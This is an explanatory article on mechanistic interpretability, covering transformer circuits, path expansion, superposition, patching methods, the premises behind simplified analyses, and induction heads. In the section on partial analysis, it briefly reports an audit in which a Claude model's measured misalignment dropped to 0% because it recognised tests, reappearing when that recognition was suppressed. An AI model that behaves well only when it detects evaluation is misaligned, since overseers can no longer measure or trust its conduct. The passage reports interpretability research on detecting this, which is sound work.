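# Simplifying assumptions in mechanistic interpretability and the restriction of analysis to particular circuit types

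## The parts of a transformer and the circuits they form

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations of its parts, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does from its machine code. Much of the field studies transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer of any useful size has too many parts to explain at once, so researchers usually explain some of them and leave out, hold constant or replace the others. This restricted analysis explains only some kinds of component, interaction or input. It rests on simplifying assumptions, which researchers treat as true of the model so that they can leave part of its computation out of the explanation. A researcher might trace how a model carries a name from one word to a later one, and take as given the mechanism that picked out the first word. Judging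 such an assumption requires knowing what the omitted part does in the full model.

### One token's route through the model

A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the text is "The Colosseum is in" and the model gives "Rome" the highest probability. The sizes below come from *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) and are for the small version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

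The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, W_E, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors at each token position. "The" has one stream, "Colosseum" has another, and so on. The streams pass in parallel through twelve blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output back in. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can remove an earlier layer's output only by adding its negative.

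An attention layer carries information between positions, which no other component does. Its twelve attention heads work in parallel. At the position of "in", a head can draw on the streams of "The", "Colosseum", "is" and "in", but never on later tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It projects the 768 numbers up to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron's value, and projects the result back down to 768 numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading of this layer as a memory, in which each neuron detects an input pattern and adds an output vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Before each attention or MLP layer, a normalization step rescales the stream's vector by its own size, which keeps training stable.

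After the last block, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector at the final position into 50,257 scores called logits, one per token. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The final vector is a sum and W_U is linear, so, apart from the last normalization, the logit for "Rome" is also a sum, with one term from the embedding, one from each head and one from each MLP layer. Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution. It measures only a component's direct effect on the logits, so a head that matters because a later MLP layer transforms its output can score close to zero.

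### Inside an attention head

The usual description of a head involves four matrices. For each position the head computes a query vector (with W_Q), a key vector (W_K) and a value vector (W_V). It compares queries with keys to get weights, averages the values by those weights, and projects the average back into the stream (W_O). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this in an equivalent form that would be slow to run but is much easier to reason about:

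h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and h(x)_i is what the head adds at position i. A is the attention pattern, where A_ij is the weight position i gives to position j, and the weights for each i add up to one. The four matrices combine into two, W_OV = W_O W_V and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax.) In GPT-2, each combined matrix is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, the dimension of one head, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

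The rewriting is useful because it separates the head into two parts. W_QK, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what information the head moves from the attended position and how the head writes it to the destination.

It also shows where the non-linearity sits. Say that at the position of "in" a head puts weight 0.9 on "Colosseum" and 0.1 on "The". Its output is 0.9 times W_OV applied to the first vector plus 0.1 times W_OV applied to the second. With those weights fixed, this is a plain linear function: double both input vectors and the output doubles. But the weights themselves depend on x, and x enters the score twice, once on each side of W_QK. Double every vector and every score quadruples. The softmax then exponentiates the scores, so a ratio of 9 to 1 between the weights becomes 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1, and "The" all but vanishes from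 the output. (Normalization would undo a plain doubling, but changes in a vector's direction upset the weights in the same way.)

Elhage and colleagues turned this into a procedure that runs the model once on a prompt, records every attention pattern, and then runs the model again with the patterns fixed at their recorded values. If we ignore normalization, the logits of an attention-only model on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Holding a non-linear quantity at its value on one prompt is called freezing.

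The same method does not work for an MLP layer, because the effect of two contributions together is not generally the sum of their separate effects. The layer's output is W_out g(W_in x), where g is a non-linear function. In GPT-2, g is GELU, a smooth curve that lets positive values through and reduces most negative ones to nearly zero. With a simpler function that sets negatives to exactly zero, inputs of 3 and −2 give outputs of 3 and 0, which sum to 3, but the combined input of 1 gives 1.

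In an attention head, the non-linear part only computes the attention weights, and the content passes through a separate linear map. In an MLP layer, all the content passes through the non-linear function g, so freezing the neurons' activations makes the output a constant that no longer depends on the input. Fixing the ratio between each neuron's output and its input instead makes the layer linear, and some of the attribution methods that Ferrando and colleagues survey do linearize it. But the resulting matrix changes with the input, because each of the thousands of neurons has its own ratio at each position, whereas a head's W_OV is the same on every prompt.

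### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

The split pays off most clearly in a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layer. Leave out position and normalization, and write t_j for the token at position j, as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The stream starts as W_E t_j, the heads add their outputs, and W_U reads off the logits. Multiplying everything out gives

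logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads. A product of layers has become a sum of paths, each running from a token at one end to the logits at the other. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion.

The first term, W_U W_E, is the direct path. It maps the current token to a prediction without using information from any other position, so it can represent only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with no layers, this term is the whole model, which can at best approximate the statistics of adjacent token pairs.

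Each head can attend from the current token B back to one earlier token A, and its term then changes the probability of a possible next token C. This pattern, "A ... B C", is called a skip-trigram. Some skip-trigrams in the 2021 models look odd until one knows how the tokenizer splits words. It treats " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", so a head learned to attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

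Two vocabulary-by-vocabulary matrices completely describe the head in this setting. The full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the attention score from B to A for every pair of tokens A and B. The full OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, contains the amount by which attending to A raises or lowers the logit of C, for every pair A and C. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so the matrices are readable in principle but too large to read in full.

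No entry covers A, B and C together, which causes visible errors. Suppose a head learns that "keep ... in" should lead to "mind" and "keep ... at" to "bay". The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV circuit then acts only on "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case, including in the wrong phrases "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

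With a second attention layer, the expansion gains terms that pass through two heads in sequence. With twelve heads per layer and frozen attention patterns, there are 169 paths to the logits: the direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair. The pairs act like extra heads ("virtual attention heads"), each with its own pattern and OV matrix. The first layer's output also enters the second layer's queries and keys, so earlier heads affect where later heads attend. A list of logit paths doesn't show this effect. An MLP layer interrupts the expansion, so paths run up to its neurons and start again from them, with the activation function g in between.

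### Features and superposition

The matrices above are described in terms of tokens, but a model's internal vectors contain much more than token identity. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of a curve at a given angle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports individual neurons that detect such curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, the space of all values that a layer's vector can have. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

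A feature is harder to define exactly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so it includes even an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a protein-folding model may have learned but no chemist yet understands. The third, which they adopt as a working definition, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it alone. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

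The same paper is the main source for superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons or dimensions. Its simplest example is a tiny network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent nine times out of ten, it represented all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on each of the other two. A non-linear function can filter out the negative readings. The positive ones remain as noise, which causes little error overall as long as features seldom occur together.

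The paper left open how far this carries over to large models, though Ferrando and colleagues cite later evidence of superposition in the early layers of a language model. Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

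### Circuits, and how to test for them

A circuit is a set of model parts, with the connections among them, that researchers think produces one behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other part of the model matters in this example. Real circuits are messier, but this one is enough to show how the tests work.

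Ablation means removing a part's contribution to see what changes. For instance, if setting the head's output to zero knocks "Prize" out of first place, the head was contributing to that prediction. But zero is an arbitrary value and may push the model into a state that no real text produces, so researchers often substitute the part's average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its value on some other input (resample ablation). These substitutes remove less information than zeroing does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is an English sentence, the average still encodes that the text is English, so the ablation can't show what depends on that information.

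Activation patching copies a part's value from one run of the model into another. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of an MLP layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original and checks whether the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompt that supplies the saved output determines what the experiment tests, so a researcher looking for the parts that represent the language would instead patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro".

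The direction of patching also affects what it tests. Patching from an altered prompt into the original, called noising, tests which parts the behaviour needs, and is the same operation as resample ablation. Patching from the original into an altered prompt, called denoising, tests which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the altered prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising these four parts one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output does not restore the behaviour while the embedding of "Peace" is still wrong. Path patching is more precise. It changes only what one part receives from another and leaves all other inputs within the model alone, so it can show whether the head acts through the neuron or directly on the logits.

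### The circuits that analyses single out

The word "circuit" covers different kinds of objects. QK circuits and OV circuits are matrices inside a single head. Every head has one of each, whether or not anyone has linked the head to a behaviour, and an analysis may cover only one of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) restates both in terms of features. The OV circuit of a copying head turns a feature X into "say X", a feature that makes the model output X. The OV circuit of a previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". The QK circuit matches features at the current position with features at earlier ones.

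Several attention heads in different layers can form a circuit. The best-known small example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, whose output becomes part of the induction head's keys. Larger circuits complete prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

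In a circuit that runs through MLP layers, the nodes are features and the connections are the influence of one feature on another. In InceptionV1, which has no attention heads, Olah and colleagues could often use single neurons as the nodes, and they traced how detectors for wheels and windows feed into a car detector. Single neurons are harder to use as nodes in language models because of polysemanticity. In many analyses, researchers therefore replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that imitates the layer, and treat its units as the features.

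## Kinds of simplifying assumption and the argument they support

Researchers simplify a model both when they replace an MLP layer with a transcoder and when they rewrite an attention head in terms of W_QK and W_OV, but only the replacement can introduce an error. Simplifying assumptions differ in how they alter the model, and therefore in how they can mislead, so it helps to sort them before evaluating explanations that rely on them.

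### Five kinds of simplification

An exact rewriting changes the form of a computation but keeps its result on every input. One example is folding biases into the weights. A layer usually multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then adds a fixed vector b, the bias. Elhage and colleagues drop biases from their equations because any model with biases can be rewritten as one without them, by giving the input an extra dimension that always equals one and storing b as an extra column of W. With a weight of 2 and a bias of 3, an input of 5 gives 2 × 5 + 3 = 13. If the input is written as (5, 1) and the weights as (2, 3), the product is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13. The results match for any x, so an explanation of the rewritten layer also explains the original.

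Folding the biases into other weights is only algebra, but the same approach is only partly exact for normalization. The fixed weights of the normalization step fold into the neighbouring matrices, but its scaling factor does not, because it varies with the input. Ignoring that factor is therefore an assumption about the model.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the normalization denominators as well as the attention patterns. For a given prompt, the input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features.

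Omission leaves a whole type of component out of the explanation. In 2022 researchers published the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which completes sentences like the "John and Mary" example. The circuit contains over two dozen attention heads. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the researchers did not try to explain the MLP layers. A more drastic omission is to train a model with no MLP layers.

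Substitution puts a simpler object in place of a part. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and let the result run on its own. Their largest version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy ones.)

Restricting the inputs leaves the model unchanged but limits the claim to those inputs. A researcher picks a task, collects prompts for it and looks for a circuit on those prompts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the researcher defines the task, and the model may not treat it as a single task.

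Most analyses combine several of these assumptions. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, freeze the remaining non-linearities, analyse one prompt at a time, and then prune the resulting graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour it explained.

### Why freezing is not an exact rewriting

Freezing attention patterns is hard to classify under this division. If a researcher records an attention pattern on a prompt and then reruns the model on the same prompt with that pattern frozen, the logits are identical. Freezing is exact in this case, and by that test it belongs with bias folding. But if anything in the prompt or the model changes, the frozen pattern may be wrong.

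For example, suppose a model multiplies a number x by a weight that also depends on x. In the simplest case the weight is x itself, so the output is x². Freezing the weight at its value for x = 3 changes the output to 3x. Both versions give 9 at x = 3, but at x = 3.1 the true output is 9.61 and the frozen one is 9.3.

Ameisen and colleagues address this problem by building a local replacement model for a single prompt. They freeze attention and normalization and add back the transcoder's errors, so that every activation and output matches the original model's exactly. They warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms, and loosely compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

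Freezing can be less accurate than a first-order Taylor approximation, even for a very small change. The Taylor approximation of x² at 3 is 6x − 9, which has the correct slope, 6, and gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. The frozen version has a slope of 3 because it counts the change in x but not the change in the weight.

Whether a simplification is exact therefore depends on the question. The frozen model gives an exact account of how the contributions on a given prompt add up to the output, but it may give a badly wrong answer about what would have happened if one word had been different. Bias folding is safe for both questions, so freezing needs its own category.

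### The argument from a simplification to an explanation

Suppose a researcher has left something out, found a circuit in what remains, and concluded that the circuit explains the behaviour. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these premises:

Premise 1: The retained parts are separable from the rest of the model.

Premise 2: For this behaviour, the omitted parts are negligible or constant.

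Premise 3: The retained parts work the same way when the omitted parts are present.

Premise 4: What holds on the cases studied holds on others.

Conclusion: The retained circuit explains the behaviour.

An exact rewriting needs none of the premises. Restricting the inputs needs only Premise 4, and only if the researcher then makes claims about other inputs. Freezing relies on the word "constant" in Premise 2. Omitting the MLP layers needs all the premises.

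Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but Premise 2 can be true when Premise 3 is false. For example, an MLP layer might write the same vector into the stream on every prompt of some task, and a later attention head might need this vector to attend to the right word. Premise 2 would be true because the layer's output is constant. But a researcher who studied the head without the layer would see it attend somewhere else, so Premise 3 would be false.

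### Are the parts separable?

Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural components. Attention heads can be as polysemantic as neurons, and some representations seem to be spread over several heads or layers. If so, a list of heads and neurons does not match the units that carry out the computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) names compositionality, the idea that complex computations arise from simpler, modular ones, as a core assumption of mechanistic interpretability that still needs a formal statement.

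The classic defence of taking complex things apart is *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). Herbert Simon, a social scientist, thought that scientists constantly treat very complicated things as elementary, as astronomers do with whole stars, and that careful ones can usually do so safely. He explained this by near-decomposability. *Complex systems* (2011), a post on the blog Understanding Society, calls a system decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts, and nearly decomposable if the parts affect one another only slightly compared with the overall workings of the system. Simon's example, recounted in Psych Safety's summary of the essay, is heat flowing through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Over short periods, the temperature of one cubicle hardly depends on the rest of the building. Over longer periods, only the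 combined effect of the other parts matters to it, so a scientist can study one part without tracing every interaction.

A transformer is like this in some respects. Each head uses only a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact, as Elhage and colleagues note. But the MLP neurons can't all have a dimension of the stream to themselves, because by layer 25 of a typical 50-layer model there are about 100 of them upstream for each dimension.

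Simon's reason for expecting near-decomposability doesn't carry over easily to neural networks either. In his parable, two watchmakers make watches with 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other must finish each watch in one go and starts over if interrupted. If each added part carries a 1% chance of interruption, the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon argued that evolution favours systems built from stable subassemblies for the same reason. But training a neural network adjusts all the weights together in small steps, with no unfinished assembly to lose, so the parable gives little reason to expect that training will produce separable parts.

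Some networks do divide up their work, though. Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) describes a system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built in 1991 from three networks and a fourth that chose among them. When the system was trained to report either the location or the identity of a letter, a network without hidden units came to handle location and one with hidden units came to handle identity, although nobody had assigned the tasks. But the designers did supply the separate networks, whereas a transformer's designers do not build a separate network for each behaviour.

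William Bechtel and Robert Richardson gave the standard description of the procedure. Decomposition means working out which smaller tasks a system must perform, and localization means finding the components that perform them. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) applies both ideas to neural networks and adds that localization requires a researcher to show that something inside the system performs each function. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson treat the two as useful but fallible heuristics. Critics such as Silberstein and Chemero think they sometimes fail outright, and argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both.

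Bechtel's best reply is that decomposition requires only what he calls first-order independence, not isolated parts. The parts can influence one another as long as a researcher can still say what each one does. For example, a well-known map of the macaque visual system has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible, yet different regions handle colour, shape and movement.

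Non-linearity is a harder objection to answer. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a later post on the same blog, observes that the 1962 essay does not account for it. When small differences in one part of a system can produce large differences elsewhere, a weak connection may still have a large effect. A softmax can behave this way when two attention scores are close. No general argument establishes near-decomposability in advance, so it has to be measured for each circuit.

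The premise also doesn't require a single correct way to divide the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and that different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes. This helps answer the objection that sparse features split into finer ones as the dictionary grows, but it doesn't help a researcher whose chosen parts fail to predict the effects of intervening on them.

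### What the omitted parts do

Researchers can test Premise 2 by ablating the omitted parts and checking whether the behaviour survives. However, self-repair can make an important part look negligible, because other components may take over when it is disabled. Sharkey and colleagues add that some components suppress the correct answer, and a search for components that improve performance will miss them.

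Treating part of a model as constant can also hide important effects. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the unfinished phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which their method holds fixed.

The part of a model's computation that a simplified description leaves out can also affect much of its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted a sparse dictionary with 16 million features into GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An error that looks modest on one scale can account for most of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one.

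The best reply is to limit the premise to one behaviour and test it strictly. GPT-4's general losses may have no bearing on that behaviour. Gao describes circuits that still work when everything outside them is set to its average value over the whole pretraining distribution, which is a stricter test than averaging over the task's own prompts. These circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, compared with more than 1,500 channels in the IOI circuit's heads. But Gao's team trained new models to have sparse connections, so the result shows that the premise can be true of a transformer but doesn't show how often it is true of ordinary ones.

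Premise 3 needs a different test, because a simplified model can give the right output for the wrong reason. Ameisen and colleagues perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects match those their graph predicts. The results agree qualitatively, with some deviations. This is evidence for the premise, though it covers only the perturbations they tried.

Biologists face the same difficulty. The thesis *Decomposing complexity* examines biochemists who study the isolated parts of a pathway and use the results to explain the whole. It rejects the objection that pathways have emergent behaviour, so studying parts in isolation is not hopeless in principle. Bechtel's history of language research suggests what the practice looks like when it succeeds. In 1861 Broca attributed articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex. This account was wrong in a way that later evidence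 could expose. Wernicke's work then divided language into several tasks in different areas, and later models added feedback among them.

### From the cases studied to others

The evidence against Premise 4 is the most direct. Sharkey and colleagues cite the 2024 work on faithfulness metrics, which found that performance varies widely within a single task, so a circuit can match the model on average and still describe any particular prompt badly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe a 2023 DeepMind analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

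A defender can reply that all experimental science generalizes from selected cases. Geneticists learned a great deal about other animals from fruit flies, but they also checked their findings in those animals. Without such checks, the four-premise argument shows only that the circuit explains the behaviour on inputs like those studied, and the scope of that claim depends heavily on which inputs count as similar.

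### Starting where progress is possible

Many restricted analyses rest on a weaker argument, which avoids most of these objections. Nobody can explain everything at once, so researchers should begin where they can make progress. Elhage and colleagues, for example, left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness. This argument justifies doing the work, but not concluding that the circuit explains the behaviour.

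Such omissions have long been accepted in science. Physicists, for example, calculate the path of a falling ball as if there were no air. Philosophers call the deliberate use of a false assumption idealization. In work discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, William Wimsatt emphasizes the value of false models to limited beings in a complex world. But physicists know how air would affect the ball and can add it to the calculation. A researcher who omits the MLP layers can measure how much the output changes, but usually can't say what computation was left out.

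The main objection to this strategy is that it favors whatever is easy to see. Sharkey and colleagues, who call this "streetlight interpretability", note that researchers have chosen tasks because they are simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. The published successes are then a poor guide to how much of a model the same methods can explain. Simon raised a similar problem in *The Architecture of Complexity*, where he allowed that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape our observation and understanding. If networks contain computations of that kind, a field that studies only separable circuits will keep finding those circuits and miss the other computations.

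Broca's example is the best answer, but a simple account is a good start only if someone then looks for evidence that would disprove it.

### The dispute over partial analysis

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that partial understanding is often enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. In its view, networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and researchers can accomplish a lot by understanding the legible part. The team's leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from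 a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate tool, did no better.

Gao argues for full understanding by comparing it to debugging. A programmer who adds print statements learns a few facts per experiment, while one who uses a debugger may discover several false assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to differ from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. The Sonnet audit illustrates this worry. In a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team concedes that the subtracted direction might itself have caused the misbehaviour, though it doubts this. A fuller account of the mechanism could show whether it did.

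But full understanding may be unattainable. Gao himself reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics his field can devise. A commenter on his post argued that even one perfectly reliable answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would make the answer wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are more pessimistic. They doubt that anyone can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and they think that compression discards the edge cases, where many of the risks lie. They think AI researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, so a mechanistic explanation need not start at the lowest one. Their reply answers the charge of reductionism but doesn't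 address the loss of edge cases.

The disagreement is largely about how much the unexplained part of a model matters, which depends on the purpose of the analysis. A researcher who wants to change a behaviour can test an intervention directly and may never need to know what the analysis left out. Someone who wants to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour does need to know, because the behaviour could arise in the unexplained part however well the analysis explains the rest.

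## Studying simpler models in place of full ones

A researcher who can't explain MLP layers can train a model without them. Explaining that model doesn't require leaving out any MLP layers, so researchers make the simplifying assumption later, when they apply the result to a model that has them.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models with at most two layers, while GPT-3 already had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. Leaving out MLPs let them focus on attention heads, which earlier circuit research on image classifiers had not needed to address. They had also made little progress in understanding MLP neurons, except for some about 5% of the way into a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

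### How much the omission removes

By their estimate, MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The figure follows from the sizes of the matrices. If the residual stream has d dimensions, the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer have 4d² entries between them. The MLP layer projects d numbers up to 4d and back down again, which takes 8d². In the small GPT-2, that makes about 2.4 million attention weights and 4.7 million MLP weights in each block. (The count leaves out the embeddings.)

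About a third of a standard transformer's parameters lie outside its MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues expected a theory of attention to explain less than that third, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. In the hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for example, someone who ignored the neuron would know what the head moves but not why.

Still, they expected part of the work to carry over, since ordinary transformers also contain circuits in which heads interact mainly with one another and with the embeddings. Their main example was the induction head.

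### How an induction head works

Ten of the twelve heads in their one-layer model copied tokens to a significant degree. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and makes the model more likely to predict them. What followed the current token the last time it appeared does not affect which tokens the head attends to.

That determines the choice in an induction head. In a passage about the Dursleys, for example, the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". The name has appeared once, and the text has now reached "urs" for the second time.

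1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it. At the first "leys", it has written into the stream that the previous token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these streams. Its key at the first "leys" therefore describes "urs", so the key has shifted by one position.
3. At the second "urs", the head's query describes "urs" itself. It matches the shifted key, and the head attends to the first "leys".
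4. The head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "leys".

The algebra is short if we leave out position and normalization. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains W_E t_j plus the previous-token head's output, W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1). The induction head's score from position i to position j then includes the term

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

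The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If its diagonal entries are large, the score is high whenever the token before position j matches the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output enters another head's keys. Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values. A one-layer model has no earlier head to shift the key, so its key at "leys" can only contain information about "leys".

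They tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language don't help, but the heads still attended to the right position. They also checked the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, meaning that it maps certain combinations of tokens to positive multiples of themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for both matching and copying. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to be output when the head attends to them.

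The eigenvalue check also benefits from the model's small size, because it treats token embeddings as the features that heads read. According to Anthropic's 2025 note, this works especially well in small models. A head deep in a large model may read features that no single token's embedding captures.

"Match and copy" is itself a simplification, even for two-layer models. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that the same circuit can produce smoothed estimates. With very large attention weights, the circuit counts only what followed exact matches. With smaller ones, it also assigns some probability based on shorter matches and on estimates that ignore the context, much as older statistical language models did for phrases that were rare in their training data.

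### Dropping the longer paths, and a correction

The induction head leaves a lot of the two-layer model unexplained, including the 144 paths to the logits that run through a pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues saw no significant V-composition and ignored these paths, but many small terms can add up to a large one. They therefore measured the total effect by running the model several times:

1. Run the model and record every attention pattern.
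2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path from token to logits is left. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in run 2. The heads computed those from the bare embeddings, so the logits now include every path through one head and none through two. Save the new outputs and record the loss.
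4. Repeat with the outputs saved in run 3, which brings in the paths through two heads.

The fall in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths just added. Paths through two heads had a small effect, so the researchers dropped them and focused on the direct path and the individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

Elhage and colleagues say clearly that the result rules out only V-composition. The frozen attention patterns come from the full model, so they already reflect everything the first layer does to steer the second layer's attention. An induction head can't work without the previous-token head, yet the test counts the induction head's output as a path through one head. The result is also based on one small model and an average loss, and the researchers suspected that paths through several heads matter more in larger models.

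After publication, they found a bug in the code for a chart meant to measure how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For every pair, the code should have multiplied the heads' matrices and taken the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), relative to the norms of the separate matrices. To save computing time, it reordered the product first, which preserves the trace but can change the norm. For example, let A be a 2-by-2 matrix with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere, and let B have a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. Then AB is all zeros, while BA equals A and has norm 1.

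The wrong number measured how far an induction head's query draws on the same subspace that the previous-token head writes to. Induction heads score high on this because of how they work, so the chart showed them clearly and hid other composition. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The account of the basic mechanism still held, but the model was more complex than the original text had suggested in concluding that most heads take part in no substantive composition. The faulty chart agreed with what the researchers already believed, which may be why it looked right to them.

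### Do induction heads drive in-context learning in full models?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later ones, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in transformers of any size. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, and graded their evidence by type of model:

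| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

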